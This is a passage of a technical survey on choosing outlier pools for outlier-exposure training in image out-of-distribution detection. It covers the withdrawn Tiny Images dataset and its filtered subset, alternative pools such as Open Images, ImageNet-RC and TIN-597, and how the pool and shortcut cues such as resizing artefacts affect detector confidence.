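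The data remained easy to get. The code page of Hendrycks and colleagues links to a mirror of the full dataset just above the subset and does not mention the withdrawal. The pytorch-ood documentation does mention it, saying that the dataset is no longer on its original website and that "the use of this dataset is discouraged by the authors", and it refers readers to the audit. It then links to a copy on archive.org. Users have to obtain the full dataset themselves before the library can read it, but the library downloads the subset automatically. The documentation describes the subset as a cleaned version often used to train more robust models and gives no warning about it, so someone new to the field could use it without learning that its source had been withdrawn.

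Part of the problem is that no single place lists the datasets that their makers have retired. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that retired datasets often remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers, and that researchers may not know whether a dataset is acceptable. It suggests giving each dataset a permanent page, with a standard report explaining why and how its makers retired it. Luccioni and colleagues had proposed a similar system, with a central directory and a report that lists the affected derivatives. Such a report for Tiny Images would have had to cover CIFAR, and might have settled in advance whether a filtered subset was acceptable.

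### What conferences allow

Conferences have more power than dataset creators to stop researchers from using a withdrawn dataset, because they can reject papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, states in its *Code of Ethics* that authors should no longer use a dataset that its original author has taken down, except to audit or critically assess it. There is no exception for comparison with earlier results. Taken literally, the rule would exclude a new outlier detector trained on the full Tiny Images.

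*About Datasets*, Kellenberger's help page for conference authors, says that papers should generally avoid withdrawn datasets, but it allows exceptions when authors feel that no other fair comparison is possible. They must then explain in detail why they need the withdrawn dataset, and should expect close scrutiny. The page recommends leaving the dataset out and, if necessary, saying that this affects some comparisons. Reviewers are not allowed to demand results on a withdrawn dataset. This rule seems especially useful for outlier exposure, where a reviewer might otherwise ask why a new method doesn't use the same outlier dataset as all the older ones.

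Neither rule covers a subset that someone else has filtered. Kellenberger's examples include DukeMTMC-ReID, a subset of DukeMTMC, but its makers were not trying to remove the problem that led to the withdrawal. Luccioni and colleagues point out that when a dataset disappears, researchers often cannot tell whether the reasons also apply to its derivatives.

### Is the subset a compromise or continued use?

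The case for the subset is that it keeps what outlier exposure needs, varied pictures processed like CIFAR's, and drops much of what the audit objected to. Because it is a fixed file, different groups can train on exactly the same pictures. It is also closer to the data used in the experiments of 2018 to 2020 than pictures from another source would be. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing the offensive classes. Researchers who use the subset nearly always use CIFAR too, so they already rely on pictures from the same source.

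The case against using the 300,000-image subset starts from the creators' statement, which asked people to delete their copies of the dataset. The creators had considered cleaning it but decided against it because nobody could guarantee the result, as there were too many pictures to check and they were hard to make out. The subset solves only the first problem. At one picture per second, a person could look through it in about 83 hours, or a couple of weeks' work. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not report having done this, and the pictures are still hard to make out, so "debiased" is a strong word for what they describe. Peng and colleagues also caution that cleaning can change who appears in a dataset, and the filters are too thinly documented for anyone to know whether that happened here.

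Another question is who has the authority to retire a dataset. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) describes degrees of retirement, from an update that keeps a benchmark's sound parts to complete removal. Its proposal would let outsiders, such as government agencies or industry groups, retire a benchmark when its developers have abandoned it or are badly placed to judge. In the case of Tiny Images, the developers chose complete removal, and outsiders produced what amounts to an update. Whether that update is legitimate depends on how much weight one gives to the creators' wishes compared with the harm the remaining pictures might do.

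None of the filters addresses consent. If 23% of the pictures still show people, the subset contains about 69,000 pictures of people who did not agree to be in it. This is the most serious objection in principle, but it is not a good reason to prefer the usual replacements, because Prabhu and Birhane also report zero consensual images in ImageNet, Open Images and Places. In Open Images, they found photographs of children and confirmed with the uploader that there was no consent. They argue that a Creative Commons licence covers who may copy a photograph, but does not establish that the person in it agreed to become training data.

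The tiny pictures may even be safer for privacy than ImageNet's. Prabhu and Birhane identified people in ImageNet with a commercial face search engine, which would presumably be much harder when a whole scene is only 32 by 32 pixels. But ImageNet's makers still maintain it and have removed or blurred pictures in response to criticism, while nobody maintains Tiny Images.

The reproducibility argument for using the withdrawn images is strongest when repeating an old experiment, because changing the pool would change the experiment. It is weaker for new methods, because researchers can retrain the older methods on a pool that is still available. This takes computing time but gives a fair comparison without the withdrawn images. The subset also does not fully reproduce the old conditions, because it leaves out the CIFAR classes and the scenes that the original pool contained.

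## Which other image collections are used as pools?

Most replacements for 80 Million Tiny Images come from two collections, Open Images and ImageNet. For a CIFAR classifier, researchers shrink the photographs to CIFAR's size. For a classifier that takes larger pictures, they usually train the classifier on some of ImageNet's classes and use the rest as the pool. Many of these pools have similar names, and one name can refer to different sets of pictures.

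### Open Images at CIFAR's size

Open Images is a set of about nine million photographs that Google collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses it as the main pool for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and uses Tiny Images only for comparison with older work. The pool is the training part of version 4, which has 8,945,291 photographs of different sizes, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) also chose Open Images in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, the paper that introduced the certified detector ProoD. They avoided Tiny Images because some of its labels are offensive, although they would not have used the labels.

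The pool is about a ninth the size of Tiny Images, but it is still large enough for one training run. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains for 100 epochs with 256 photographs from the pool in each step, or about ten million in total, so training uses each photograph roughly once. The shrunken photographs take up about 27 gigabytes at one byte per colour value.

The photographs have a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 2.0, which lets anyone copy and change them, even for profit, as long as they credit the photographer. Tiny Images has no licence.

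*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* removes CIFAR's own pictures from Tiny Images but describes no such filter for Open Images. Copies of CIFAR pictures are much less likely in Open Images, because it and CIFAR have different origins. Open Images certainly contains other photographs of cats, ships and trucks, and these would be hard to remove completely. A photograph in Open Images can have several labels, and a filter for cats would work only if the labels covered every cat, even those in the background.

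Both groups also tried to keep their comparisons fair. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests its detectors on 10,000 further photographs from Open Images but excludes the result from the average because the detectors were trained on pictures of this kind. Meinke and colleagues used the original code to retrain several older detectors, including ATOM, on Open Images, so that the methods in their main comparison had the same pool.

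### ImageNet-RC, the shrunken ImageNet

ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank all of them to 64 by 64, 32 by 32 and 16 by 16 pixels. They made the smaller versions to test new classifiers, not to supply outliers. Training a strong network on the full-size photographs took months on a single graphics processor, and they wanted a test that needed less computation but was still harder than CIFAR.

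The dataset's design happens to suit use as a pool. The pictures are in the same file format as CIFAR, so existing CIFAR programs need few changes to read them. They were also shuffled before being divided into ten files, so even one file should contain every class. The 32-by-32 version takes up 4 gigabytes and the 64-by-64 version takes up 16 gigabytes, compared with 145 gigabytes for the original.

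Chen and colleagues used the shrunken ImageNet as an alternative to Tiny Images when they tested ATOM. They called it ImageNet-RC, a name that does not appear in the 2017 paper. In outlier exposure, ImageNet-RC usually refers to the 64-by-64 version. A CIFAR network takes 32-by-32 images, so its images still have to be shrunk again or cropped. A 32-by-32 crop shows only a quarter of the picture, and everything in it is twice as wide and twice as high as in a shrunken copy.

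Several later methods train on ImageNet-RC. *POEM* (2022) draws 400,000 pictures from it at random, scores each by how close it lies to the boundary between familiar images and outliers, and uses the scores to select 50,000, the number of CIFAR training images. *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses ImageNet-RC alongside the 300,000-picture subset of Tiny Images. It sorts the candidates into clusters and trains on one difficult picture from each, so that the selection doesn't concentrate on a few kinds of object.

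Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) also train on ImageNet-RC in *The Best of Both Worlds* and describe it as widely adopted. They cite, among others, the energy paper of Liu and colleagues, but that paper used Tiny Images. Errors like this make it risky to rely on a later paper for which pool an earlier method used.

#### How the shrinking changes the pictures

Chrabaszcz and colleagues resized every photograph to a square without first cropping it, which changes its proportions. In a photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, for example, a round wheel becomes an oval three quarters as wide as it is tall.

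They also compared six ways of shrinking the images by training the same small network on each version. Five led to very similar error rates. The sixth, which copies one nearby pixel instead of combining several, did worse at every learning rate they tried. Their other experiments used the "box" method, which averages the pixels in each small block.

The similar error rates suggest that the five methods preserve about the same amount of content. But a network trained to separate known images from a pool could still use slight differences in sharpness between their results, even if those differences don't affect recognising what an image shows.

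The shrunken pictures keep much of their content. A large network trained on the 32-by-32 version had the correct class among its five best guesses for 81% of the validation pictures, about as often as AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, did with full-size photographs. With 64-by-64 pictures, this rose to 87%. Shrinking affected some kinds of object far more than others. At 32 by 32, a smaller network had the correct class among its five best guesses for every trolleybus but for only 26% of plastic bags.

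#### Known classes in ImageNet-RC

ImageNet-RC keeps all 1,000 classes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) notes that some of them also occur in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but treats the images as an unlabelled pool and leaves these classes in. ImageNet-1K contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with this pool is given dogs both as a known class and as outliers.

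*The Best of Both Worlds* states that the known classes, the pool and the test outliers should share no classes. By that standard, ImageNet-RC is an odd pool to use with CIFAR.

The overlap may do less harm than the one in Tiny Images. When Chen and colleagues trained ATOM on Tiny Images, they had to skip the pool pictures that looked most familiar to the network. With ImageNet-RC, skipping none gave the best results for all three of their datasets of known classes. They attribute this to ImageNet-RC having far fewer near-duplicates of the known images. The conflict may also be small because ImageNet's dogs differ enough from CIFAR's in framing and processing for the network to tell the two apart, which would be a less welcome reason.

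### TIN-597, a filtered pool for CIFAR

Zhang and colleagues, who built the OpenOOD benchmark, wanted a CIFAR pool that shared no classes with either the known images or the test outliers. They started from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and removed two groups:

| Step | Classes removed | Classes left |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | | 1,000 |
| Remove the classes of Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets | 200 | 800 |
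| Remove classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 203 | 597 |

They used WordNet, the database of nouns that also supplied ImageNet's categories, to find the related classes. In WordNet, a container ship is a kind of ship, so a filter can catch the class "container ship" even though CIFAR-10 has only "ship". This would be much less reliable for Tiny Images, where fewer than half of the labels are correct.

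The name TIN-597 is misleading, because TIN is short for Tiny ImageNet and the set contains none of Tiny ImageNet's classes. Both sets come from ImageNet-1K, so they contain the same general kind of photograph.

Zhang and colleagues use TIN-597 as the pool for both CIFAR datasets, so it also excludes the CIFAR-100 classes on which they later test a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each class has at most 1,300 photographs, so TIN-597 has at most 776,100, compared with 1.28 million in ImageNet-RC.

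The filter also removes useful outliers, because the 203 related classes include those that are easiest to mistake for known images. Methods such as ATOM and *POEM* search for exactly these pictures. ImageNet-RC supplies more of them, but mixed with pictures that do show known classes. *The Best of Both Worlds* trains the same methods on both pools, so it is one of the few papers that allow a direct comparison.

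### Unused ImageNet classes as a pool for larger pictures

Images of 32 by 32 pixels are of little use to a network that takes 224-by-224 images, the usual size for ImageNet. The simplest solution is to train the classifier on some of ImageNet's classes and use the others as the pool. The known and pool images then have the same source and processing, much as CIFAR and Tiny Images do.

In Zhang and colleagues' version, the known classes are the 200 in ImageNet-200, and the pool is ImageNet-800, which contains the other 800. They chose these 200 because another dataset, ImageNet-R, has paintings, cartoons and other unusual renderings of the same classes, so they can test whether a detector wrongly rejects a known object shown in an unfamiliar style. *The Best of Both Worlds* uses the same known classes and pool.

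Other researchers divide ImageNet differently, so "the remaining 800 classes" can mean several things, and a class in one paper's outlier pool may be a known class in another. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) also selects 200 known classes and suggests the other 800 for outlier exposure, but its 200 belong to a different test, based on a set of difficult outliers called ImageNet-O. Zhang and colleagues made TIN-597 from yet another set of 800, the classes outside Tiny ImageNet.

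Some experiments have far fewer known classes. Jiang and colleagues train on ten ImageNet classes, called ImageNet-10, and use the other 990 as the pool. Meinke and colleagues train on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine types of animal, and use the remaining training photographs as the pool. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* does the same in one of its extra experiments.

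ImageNet's makers don't own the copyright in the photographs and provide them only for non-commercial research and teaching. These terms apply to every pool made from ImageNet, including ImageNet-RC and TIN-597. A company that wants to put a detector into a product would find Open Images easier to use.

When a classifier is trained on all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, none are left for an outlier pool. Zhang and colleagues provide no pool for such a classifier, partly because they struggled to find images that did not overlap with their test outliers. A pool would have to come from outside ImageNet-1K, and the most obvious source is the rest of ImageNet.

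### ImageNet-21K, ImageNet-22K and ImageNet-21K-P

ImageNet-1K is a small part of ImageNet, selected for a yearly competition. The full collection, as released in autumn 2011, has 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories. Researchers call it ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K, depending on whether they round the number of categories down or up. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues used it, under the name ImageNet-22K, as the pool for their Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers. They removed the ImageNet-1K photographs, which would have left about 13 million.

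A newer release, from winter 2021, has 19,167 categories and about 13 million photographs. Its makers had removed 2,674 categories because of problems with ImageNet's labels for people, many more than the 1,593 categories of people they had earlier judged potentially offensive. Researchers often call this version ImageNet-21K as well, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a pool includes about a million pictures, most of them of people, that the newer release lacks. The difference could matter for a test on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses as test outliers for CIFAR-10.

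The letter P in ImageNet-21K-P stands for "processed". Ridnik, Ben-Baruch, Noy and Zelnik-Manor introduced this version in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021), to make the full collection easier to use for pretraining. They dropped every category with fewer than 500 photographs, set aside 50 from each remaining category for validation, and shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. There are two versions of it too, because they applied the same steps to both releases:

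| Version | Categories | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, autumn 2011 (also called ImageNet-22K) | 21,841 | 14.2 million |
| ImageNet-21K, winter 2021 | 19,167 | about 13 million |
| ImageNet-21K-P, from the 2011 release | 11,221 | about 12.4 million |
| ImageNet-21K-P, from the 2021 release | 10,450 | about 11.6 million |

Cleaning the 2011 release removed almost half of the categories but only 13% of the photographs, because the dropped categories were small. This trade-off is good for pretraining but less clearly good for a pool, where variety matters more than the number of pictures, although thousands of categories remain.

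The full ImageNet collection includes ImageNet-1K, so a pool for an ImageNet-1K classifier must leave those classes out. Removing the 1,000 categories by name is not quite enough, because ImageNet also has broader categories, such as "hunting dog", that contain photographs of breeds the classifier is trained to recognize.

Researchers have also taken test outliers from the full collection. To make ImageNet-O, its creators downloaded ImageNet-22K, deleted the ImageNet-1K photographs, and kept the remaining photographs that a standard network confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class. SSB-hard, one of Zhang and colleagues' near test sets, has 49,000 photographs from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K. A pool made from everything outside ImageNet-1K would include many of the same categories as these test sets, and perhaps the same photographs, unless someone removed them.

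### Places and collections from the web

Places365 has 1.8 million photographs of scenes, which is large enough for a pool. But it has few close-ups of single objects, and researchers already use it widely as a set of test outliers in CIFAR experiments. Some of its pictures also contain known classes, so Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,305 of them from their CIFAR tests.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes experiments with a far narrower pool still, in which images of house numbers are the only training outliers. These experiments are meant to show how detectors behave when the pool and the test outliers have little in common, and few people would choose such a pool in practice.

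WebVision is a newer web collection whose images were gathered more like those in Tiny Images. It has 2.4 million pictures that Google and Flickr returned in searches for the ImageNet-1K classes, and it was built to study how well a classifier could learn from noisy search results. It would be a very poor pool for an ImageNet-1K classifier, because every search was for one of the classifier's own classes. It makes more sense for a classifier with a narrow subject, such as aircraft models, once the results of aircraft searches are removed.

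YFCC-15M has about 15 million Flickr photographs with a title or description in English. OpenAI selected them from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photographs and videos with Creative Commons licences, to train CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Nobody searched for these photographs with a list of nouns, so they may be closer to what people photograph. But the collection has no categories to remove, so a filter has to rely on the captions, and someone who writes "Sunday at Grandma's" under a photograph of a cat may not mention the cat.

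### OpenImage-O is mainly a test set

OpenImage-O, which is easy to confuse with Open Images, is a set of outliers that benchmarks use at full size to test ImageNet classifiers. It consists of 17,632 photographs from the test part of Open Images, which its makers checked by hand to exclude the classes of ImageNet-1K. The Open Images pool for CIFAR comes from the training part, is about 500 times as large, and has had no such check.

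*The Best of Both Worlds* lists the set as "Open-Image" among its test outliers. Its appendix describes the set as 7.8 times larger than ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, but the comparison was probably meant to be with ImageNet-O, which has 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues tune on part of OpenImage-O but do not train on it. They set aside a tenth of its photographs (1,763) as validation outliers for both of their ImageNet benchmarks. They use these to choose each detector's settings and to decide which copy of a network saved during training goes on to the final test. The other 15,869 photographs are available as test outliers.

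Tuning on the 1,763 photographs has a much weaker effect than training on them, because it doesn't change any network's weights. It still favours settings that work well on this kind of picture, so a score on OpenImage-O is a little less independent than a score on Textures or on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, which aren't used in the tuning. Methods with many settings can gain more from this than maximum softmax probability, which has no settings to tune.

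OpenImage-O would make a good pool for an ImageNet classifier. A person has checked every picture in it for ImageNet's classes, which is true of few other collections, and experiments on smaller tasks suggest that a pool of this size can be enough. But anyone who trained on it could no longer use it as a test set, so their results would not cover the same tests as everyone else's.

The table lists the pools that the papers above trained on, with OpenImage-O for comparison. "Research only" means non-commercial research and teaching.

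| Collection | Photographs | Picture size | Classes left out | Licence | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images v4, training part | 8,945,291 | 32 × 32 | none described | CC BY 2.0 | Meinke and colleagues |
| ImageNet-RC | 1,281,167 | 64 × 64 | none | research only | *POEM* |
| TIN-597 | at most 776,100 | 32 × 32 for CIFAR networks | Tiny ImageNet's 200 and 203 related to CIFAR | research only | Zhang and colleagues |
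| ImageNet-22K without ImageNet-1K | about 13 million | depends on the classifier | photographs of ImageNet-1K | research only | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ImageNet-800 | about 1 million | 224 × 224 | the 200 known classes | research only | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-990 | about 1.27 million | 224 × 224 | the 10 known classes | research only | Jiang and colleagues |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | full size | ImageNet-1K classes, by hand | CC BY 2.0 | testing and tuning, by Zhang and colleagues |

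## Why does the choice of pool change what a classifier learns?

A classifier trained with outlier exposure learns to distinguish the known images from the pool. Ideally, its confidence in a picture depends on how common such pictures are among the known images relative to the pool, so changing the pool changes its confidence in the same picture. Real networks often rely on simpler differences, such as the traces that a resizing method leaves in the pixels.

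### The best possible solution of the loss

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* works out what a perfect network would predict after unlimited training. The derivation takes one image $x$ at a time and uses these quantities:

- $p(x|i)$ is the density of $x$ among the known images, or roughly how common images like $x$ are there. The $i$ stands for "in-distribution".
- $p(x|o)$ is the density of $x$ in the pool.
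- $p(y|x,i)$ is the probability that an image like $x$ shows class $y$, if it comes from the known data.

As before, $K$ is the number of known classes, $f_y(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $y$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the pool term. The contribution of $x$ to the loss is

$$p(x|i)\sum_{y} p(y|x,i)\,[-\log f_y(x)] \;+\; \lambda\, p(x|o)\sum_{y}\frac{1}{K}\,[-\log f_y(x)].$$

The balance between the two parts, the correct class and the even spread, depends on

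$$p(i|x)=\frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i)+\lambda\,p(x|o)},$$

the probability that $x$ comes from the known data and not from the pool. Dividing the loss by $p(x|i)+\lambda\,p(x|o)$, which does not depend on the prediction, gives

$$-\sum_{y}\Big[\,p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i)+\frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}\Big]\log f_y(x).$$

This is the cross-entropy between the expression in brackets and the network's prediction. Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals its target, so the best prediction is

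$$f^*_y(x)=p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i)+\frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}.$$

The ideal network's output is a mixture of its ordinary class probabilities and equal probabilities for every class, and the pool determines the proportions.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier sees a photograph of a bus, and among known images such a picture would be a truck with probability 0.9. Pool A has many street scenes, so the picture is eight times as likely there as in the known data. Pool B has mostly plants and animals, and the picture is only half as likely there. With $K=10$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the confidence is:

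| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| $p(x|o)$ divided by $p(x|i)$ | 8 | 0.5 |
| $p(i|x)$ | 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 8) = 0.20 | 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.80 |
| Confidence | 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 / 10 = 0.26 | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 / 10 = 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first classifier rejects the picture of the bus and the second accepts it as a truck, although both were trained with the same known images and loss. Overlap between the pool and the test outliers is also central to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), discussed below, which trains ImageNet classifiers with Places or YFCC-15M as the pool.

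Under the formula, leaving known classes in the pool also lowers the classifier's confidence on those classes. If a certain kind of dog picture is equally common in both collections, $p(i|x)$ is 0.67, and even a perfectly clear picture of a dog gets a confidence of only 0.70.

In theory, this should not affect accuracy, because the even spread adds the same amount to every class and the most likely class stays the same. In practice, accuracy can fall. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the Tiny ImageNet training set, including its cats and dogs, as the pool for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. They attribute the drop to the known classes in the pool. But when they removed the images that seemed to show known classes from the pool and gave those images class labels, accuracy recovered only to 92.3%, so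 either the filter missed many of them or something else contributed. The loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found under covariate shift is another departure from the ideal solution.

### Confidence also depends on the classes

The pool affects only one part of the formula. The class probabilities $p(y|x,i)$ come from the known data alone, so an image can also get low confidence because its class is unclear.

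*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* illustrates the drawback with an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by country. One side of the coin differs between countries and the other is the same everywhere. For the common side, the best prediction is an even spread over the countries. If the pool consists of poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to predict the same even spread for them, so the detector cannot distinguish a poker chip from the common side of a euro. A separate reject class could distinguish them.

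But class probabilities can make up for a poor pool. Energy training relies on the pool more than outlier exposure does, because its ideal score depends only on $p(i|x)$. When *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains both methods with Open Images and tests CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, energy training reaches an AUROC of 76.9% and outlier exposure reaches 90.0%. An ordinary classifier trained without a pool reaches 89.6%, so on this near test, almost all of outlier exposure's performance comes from the class probabilities.

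### Where the theory gives no answer

If an image could occur neither in the known data nor in the pool, both densities are zero and $p(i|x)$ is zero divided by zero. The loss then does not constrain the prediction. A vast number of images fall into this category, since the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits. The network still gives each of them a confidence, which depends on how it generalises from the images it has seen.

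A pool of random noise should solve this in theory, but it fails in practice. Every possible image has some chance of appearing in the pool, and its density is the same everywhere, so $p(i|x)$ ranks images purely by how common they are in the known data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested this with a discriminator, a network whose only output is the probability that an image is known. Trained on CIFAR-10 and uniform noise, it separated the two perfectly, and its loss was almost zero within a few epochs. But its average AUROC on seven other sets of test outliers was 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Noise is so unlikely to resemble a photograph that training taught the network nothing about unfamiliar photographs.

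A second discriminator used CIFAR-10 images with a tenth of their pixels altered as its training outliers and averaged 52.9% on the same seven sets. A pool that could in theory produce any image is therefore much less useful than one that contains many relevant images.

A network sometimes generalises to images very unlike those in its pool. Using Open Images as the pool cut the share of uniform noise images that a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted from 17.5% to zero, although the pool contains no such noise. But Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure did not improve detection of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, probably because the digits look so different from natural photographs.

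The weight $\lambda$ matters most for such distant images. In experiments with CIFAR-100 and Open Images, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 lowered the FPR95 of outlier exposure from 70.3% to 37.0% on house numbers and from 56.2% to 1.7% on smooth noise. On CIFAR-10 images, which are near outliers, the FPR95 stayed at about 83%.

### House numbers as the pool

The table compares the FPR95 of an ordinary classifier with that of one trained with outlier exposure. The results come from the experiments in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that use only house numbers (SVHN) as the pool.

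| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SVHN pool | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SVHN pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 48.3% | 0.0% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Smooth noise | 62.6% | 41.3% | 65.8% | 15.9% |
| Uniform noise | 75.7% | 92.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 52.7% | 54.3% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 62.9% | 60.6% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| Tiny Images | 60.5% | 55.9% | 80.2% | 80.3% |
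| Open Images | 66.4% | 65.5% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Celebrity faces | 83.8% | 76.5% | not tested | not tested |

Both classifiers detect new house numbers almost perfectly, but they improve little on other outliers. For CIFAR-100, the pool improves detection on only one other set, smooth noise, perhaps because house-number photographs are often blurry patches of colour. Detection gets slightly worse on the remaining five sets. For CIFAR-10, detection improves modestly on faces and Tiny Images, but the classifier accepts more uniform noise than before.

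The smallest differences may be due to chance. When the same researchers trained five CIFAR-10 classifiers with Open Images as the pool, FPR95 typically varied by about half a point on CIFAR-100 and almost two points on house numbers. They do not report repeated runs with the SVHN pool.

One explanation for the poor transfer is that the training task is too easy. A network can tell digits from animals and vehicles by a few obvious features, and once it has learned those, the loss no longer pushes it to learn more. A discriminator that shared its features with a CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 100% on house numbers but only 37.3% on classrooms, so it usually rated a classroom as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 image. Its average over all seven sets other than house numbers was 58.5%. Combining its output with the class probabilities raised the average to 90.2%, which means that here too,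 most of the detection performance came from the class probabilities.

### Shortcut cues

A pool can also be too easy to tell apart from the known images because of a superficial difference, called a shortcut cue, that is unrelated to what the images show. Resizing is a common source of these cues. For example, the nearest-neighbour method copies single pixels instead of combining several, which leaves jagged edges and false patterns.

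*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that when the pool images were resized by a different method from the known images, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy on its training images, and the pool part of the loss for outlier exposure fell almost to zero. Neither detector generalised to the test outliers. The paper gives no test scores for this result, but calls it vital to avoid such easily detected details.

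The formula shows why better optimisation would not help. If every pool image has jagged edges and no known image does, then $p(i|x)$ is exactly 0 for the pool and 1 for the known images, so a network that uses only the edges is already optimal. The theory does not cover a test outlier with smooth edges, and the network will probably treat it as known.

The resizing method affects detection even in networks trained without an outlier pool. In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) shrank 10,000 pictures of scenes by several methods and tested the same detectors on each version. One detector for CIFAR-10, which looks for unusual patterns among a network's internal features, accepted 1.8% of the pictures after nearest-neighbour resizing and 49.0% after bicubic resizing, a smoother method. Maximum softmax probability was less sensitive, accepting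 41.5% and 45.5%, but its gap was larger for CIFAR-100, where it accepted 69.0% and 84.0%.

Image-processing flaws had already affected published tests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet as test outliers, and many later papers adopted them. *CSI* (2020) points out that the widely used copies contain artificial noise from faulty image processing. A score that measured only image smoothness could detect these copies as outliers, but it failed on new, correctly resized copies. If the pool has the same flaw as such a test set, a classifier can get a high score by learning to recognise the flaw.

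Even when all images are resized the same way, collections can still differ in cameras, compression, framing and how people chose the pictures. A further experiment in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* suggests that such cues still distinguish CIFAR from Open Images. A discriminator trained only to separate CIFAR-10 from Open Images had an AUROC of 99.99% on new Open Images photographs, but 58.6% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 50.1%, no better than guessing.

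Subject matter alone can hardly explain a score of 99.99%, because Open Images also contains cats, ships and trucks. The most likely explanation is that the discriminator used cues to which collection a picture came from. Such cues don't help separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, because both were drawn from Tiny Images. Tiny Images offers fewer of these cues and works better as a pool for these near outliers, as the next section describes.

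### Learning the dataset instead of the content

Ahmed (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, had already questioned tests that treat one dataset as familiar and another as unfamiliar, since every dataset carries traces of how people collected it. Yang and colleagues tested this objection by finding 1,207 pictures of CIFAR-10's classes among the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images and counting them as familiar. Three published detectors that had accepted fewer than 2% of the outliers in the original test accepted between 51% and 69% in the new one.

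A detector that recognised the dataset perfectly but ignored what the pictures show would accept about 54% of the outliers in the new test. The test has 11,207 familiar images, and to accept 95% of them, the detector would have to accept all 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and 647 of the 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet, or 54%. It couldn't tell these from the outliers, which also come from Tiny ImageNet, so it would accept about the same share of those. Two of the three detectors came close to this result. That doesn't prove they work this way, because according to Anirudh and Thiagarajan the new test also removes resizing artefacts, which would make it harder too.

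Even with Tiny ImageNet's own training images as the pool, outlier exposure did not lower the FPR95 on this test. Anirudh and Thiagarajan report 59.0%, compared with 57.8% for an energy detector that used no pool. The AUROC improved from 81.7% to 87.7%, so the classifier learned something from the pool, but not enough to separate the hardest pictures by content.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a model that overfits the differences between the known data and the pool may fail on outliers from a new source, where the difference in style is not the same.

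The proposed remedy is to let the pool contain pictures of known classes, find them during training and move them to the known data with a class label. The known data then include pictures in the pool's style, so the classifier can no longer separate known data from outliers by style alone. To find these pictures, Yang and colleagues sort all training images into 1,000 groups by similarity. If more than 80% of a group belongs to one known class, the pool pictures in that group get the same label. The 2025 method instead uses energy scores to treat the most familiar pool pictures as known and the least familiar as outliers, and leaves out the uncertain ones in between.

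With their full method, Yang and colleagues lowered the average FPR95 of outlier exposure from 50.5% to 36.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.1% to 75.5% on CIFAR-100. This fits the argument about style, but moving the known classes also means the loss no longer penalizes high confidence on cats and dogs. The experiment does not show how much each effect contributed to the gain.

Detectors for larger images have a similar bias. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set with new classes but as little change in style as possible. They found that detectors responded more strongly to covariate shift than to new classes, so a pool in a different style could reinforce this bias.

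## How much do scores change when the pool is replaced?

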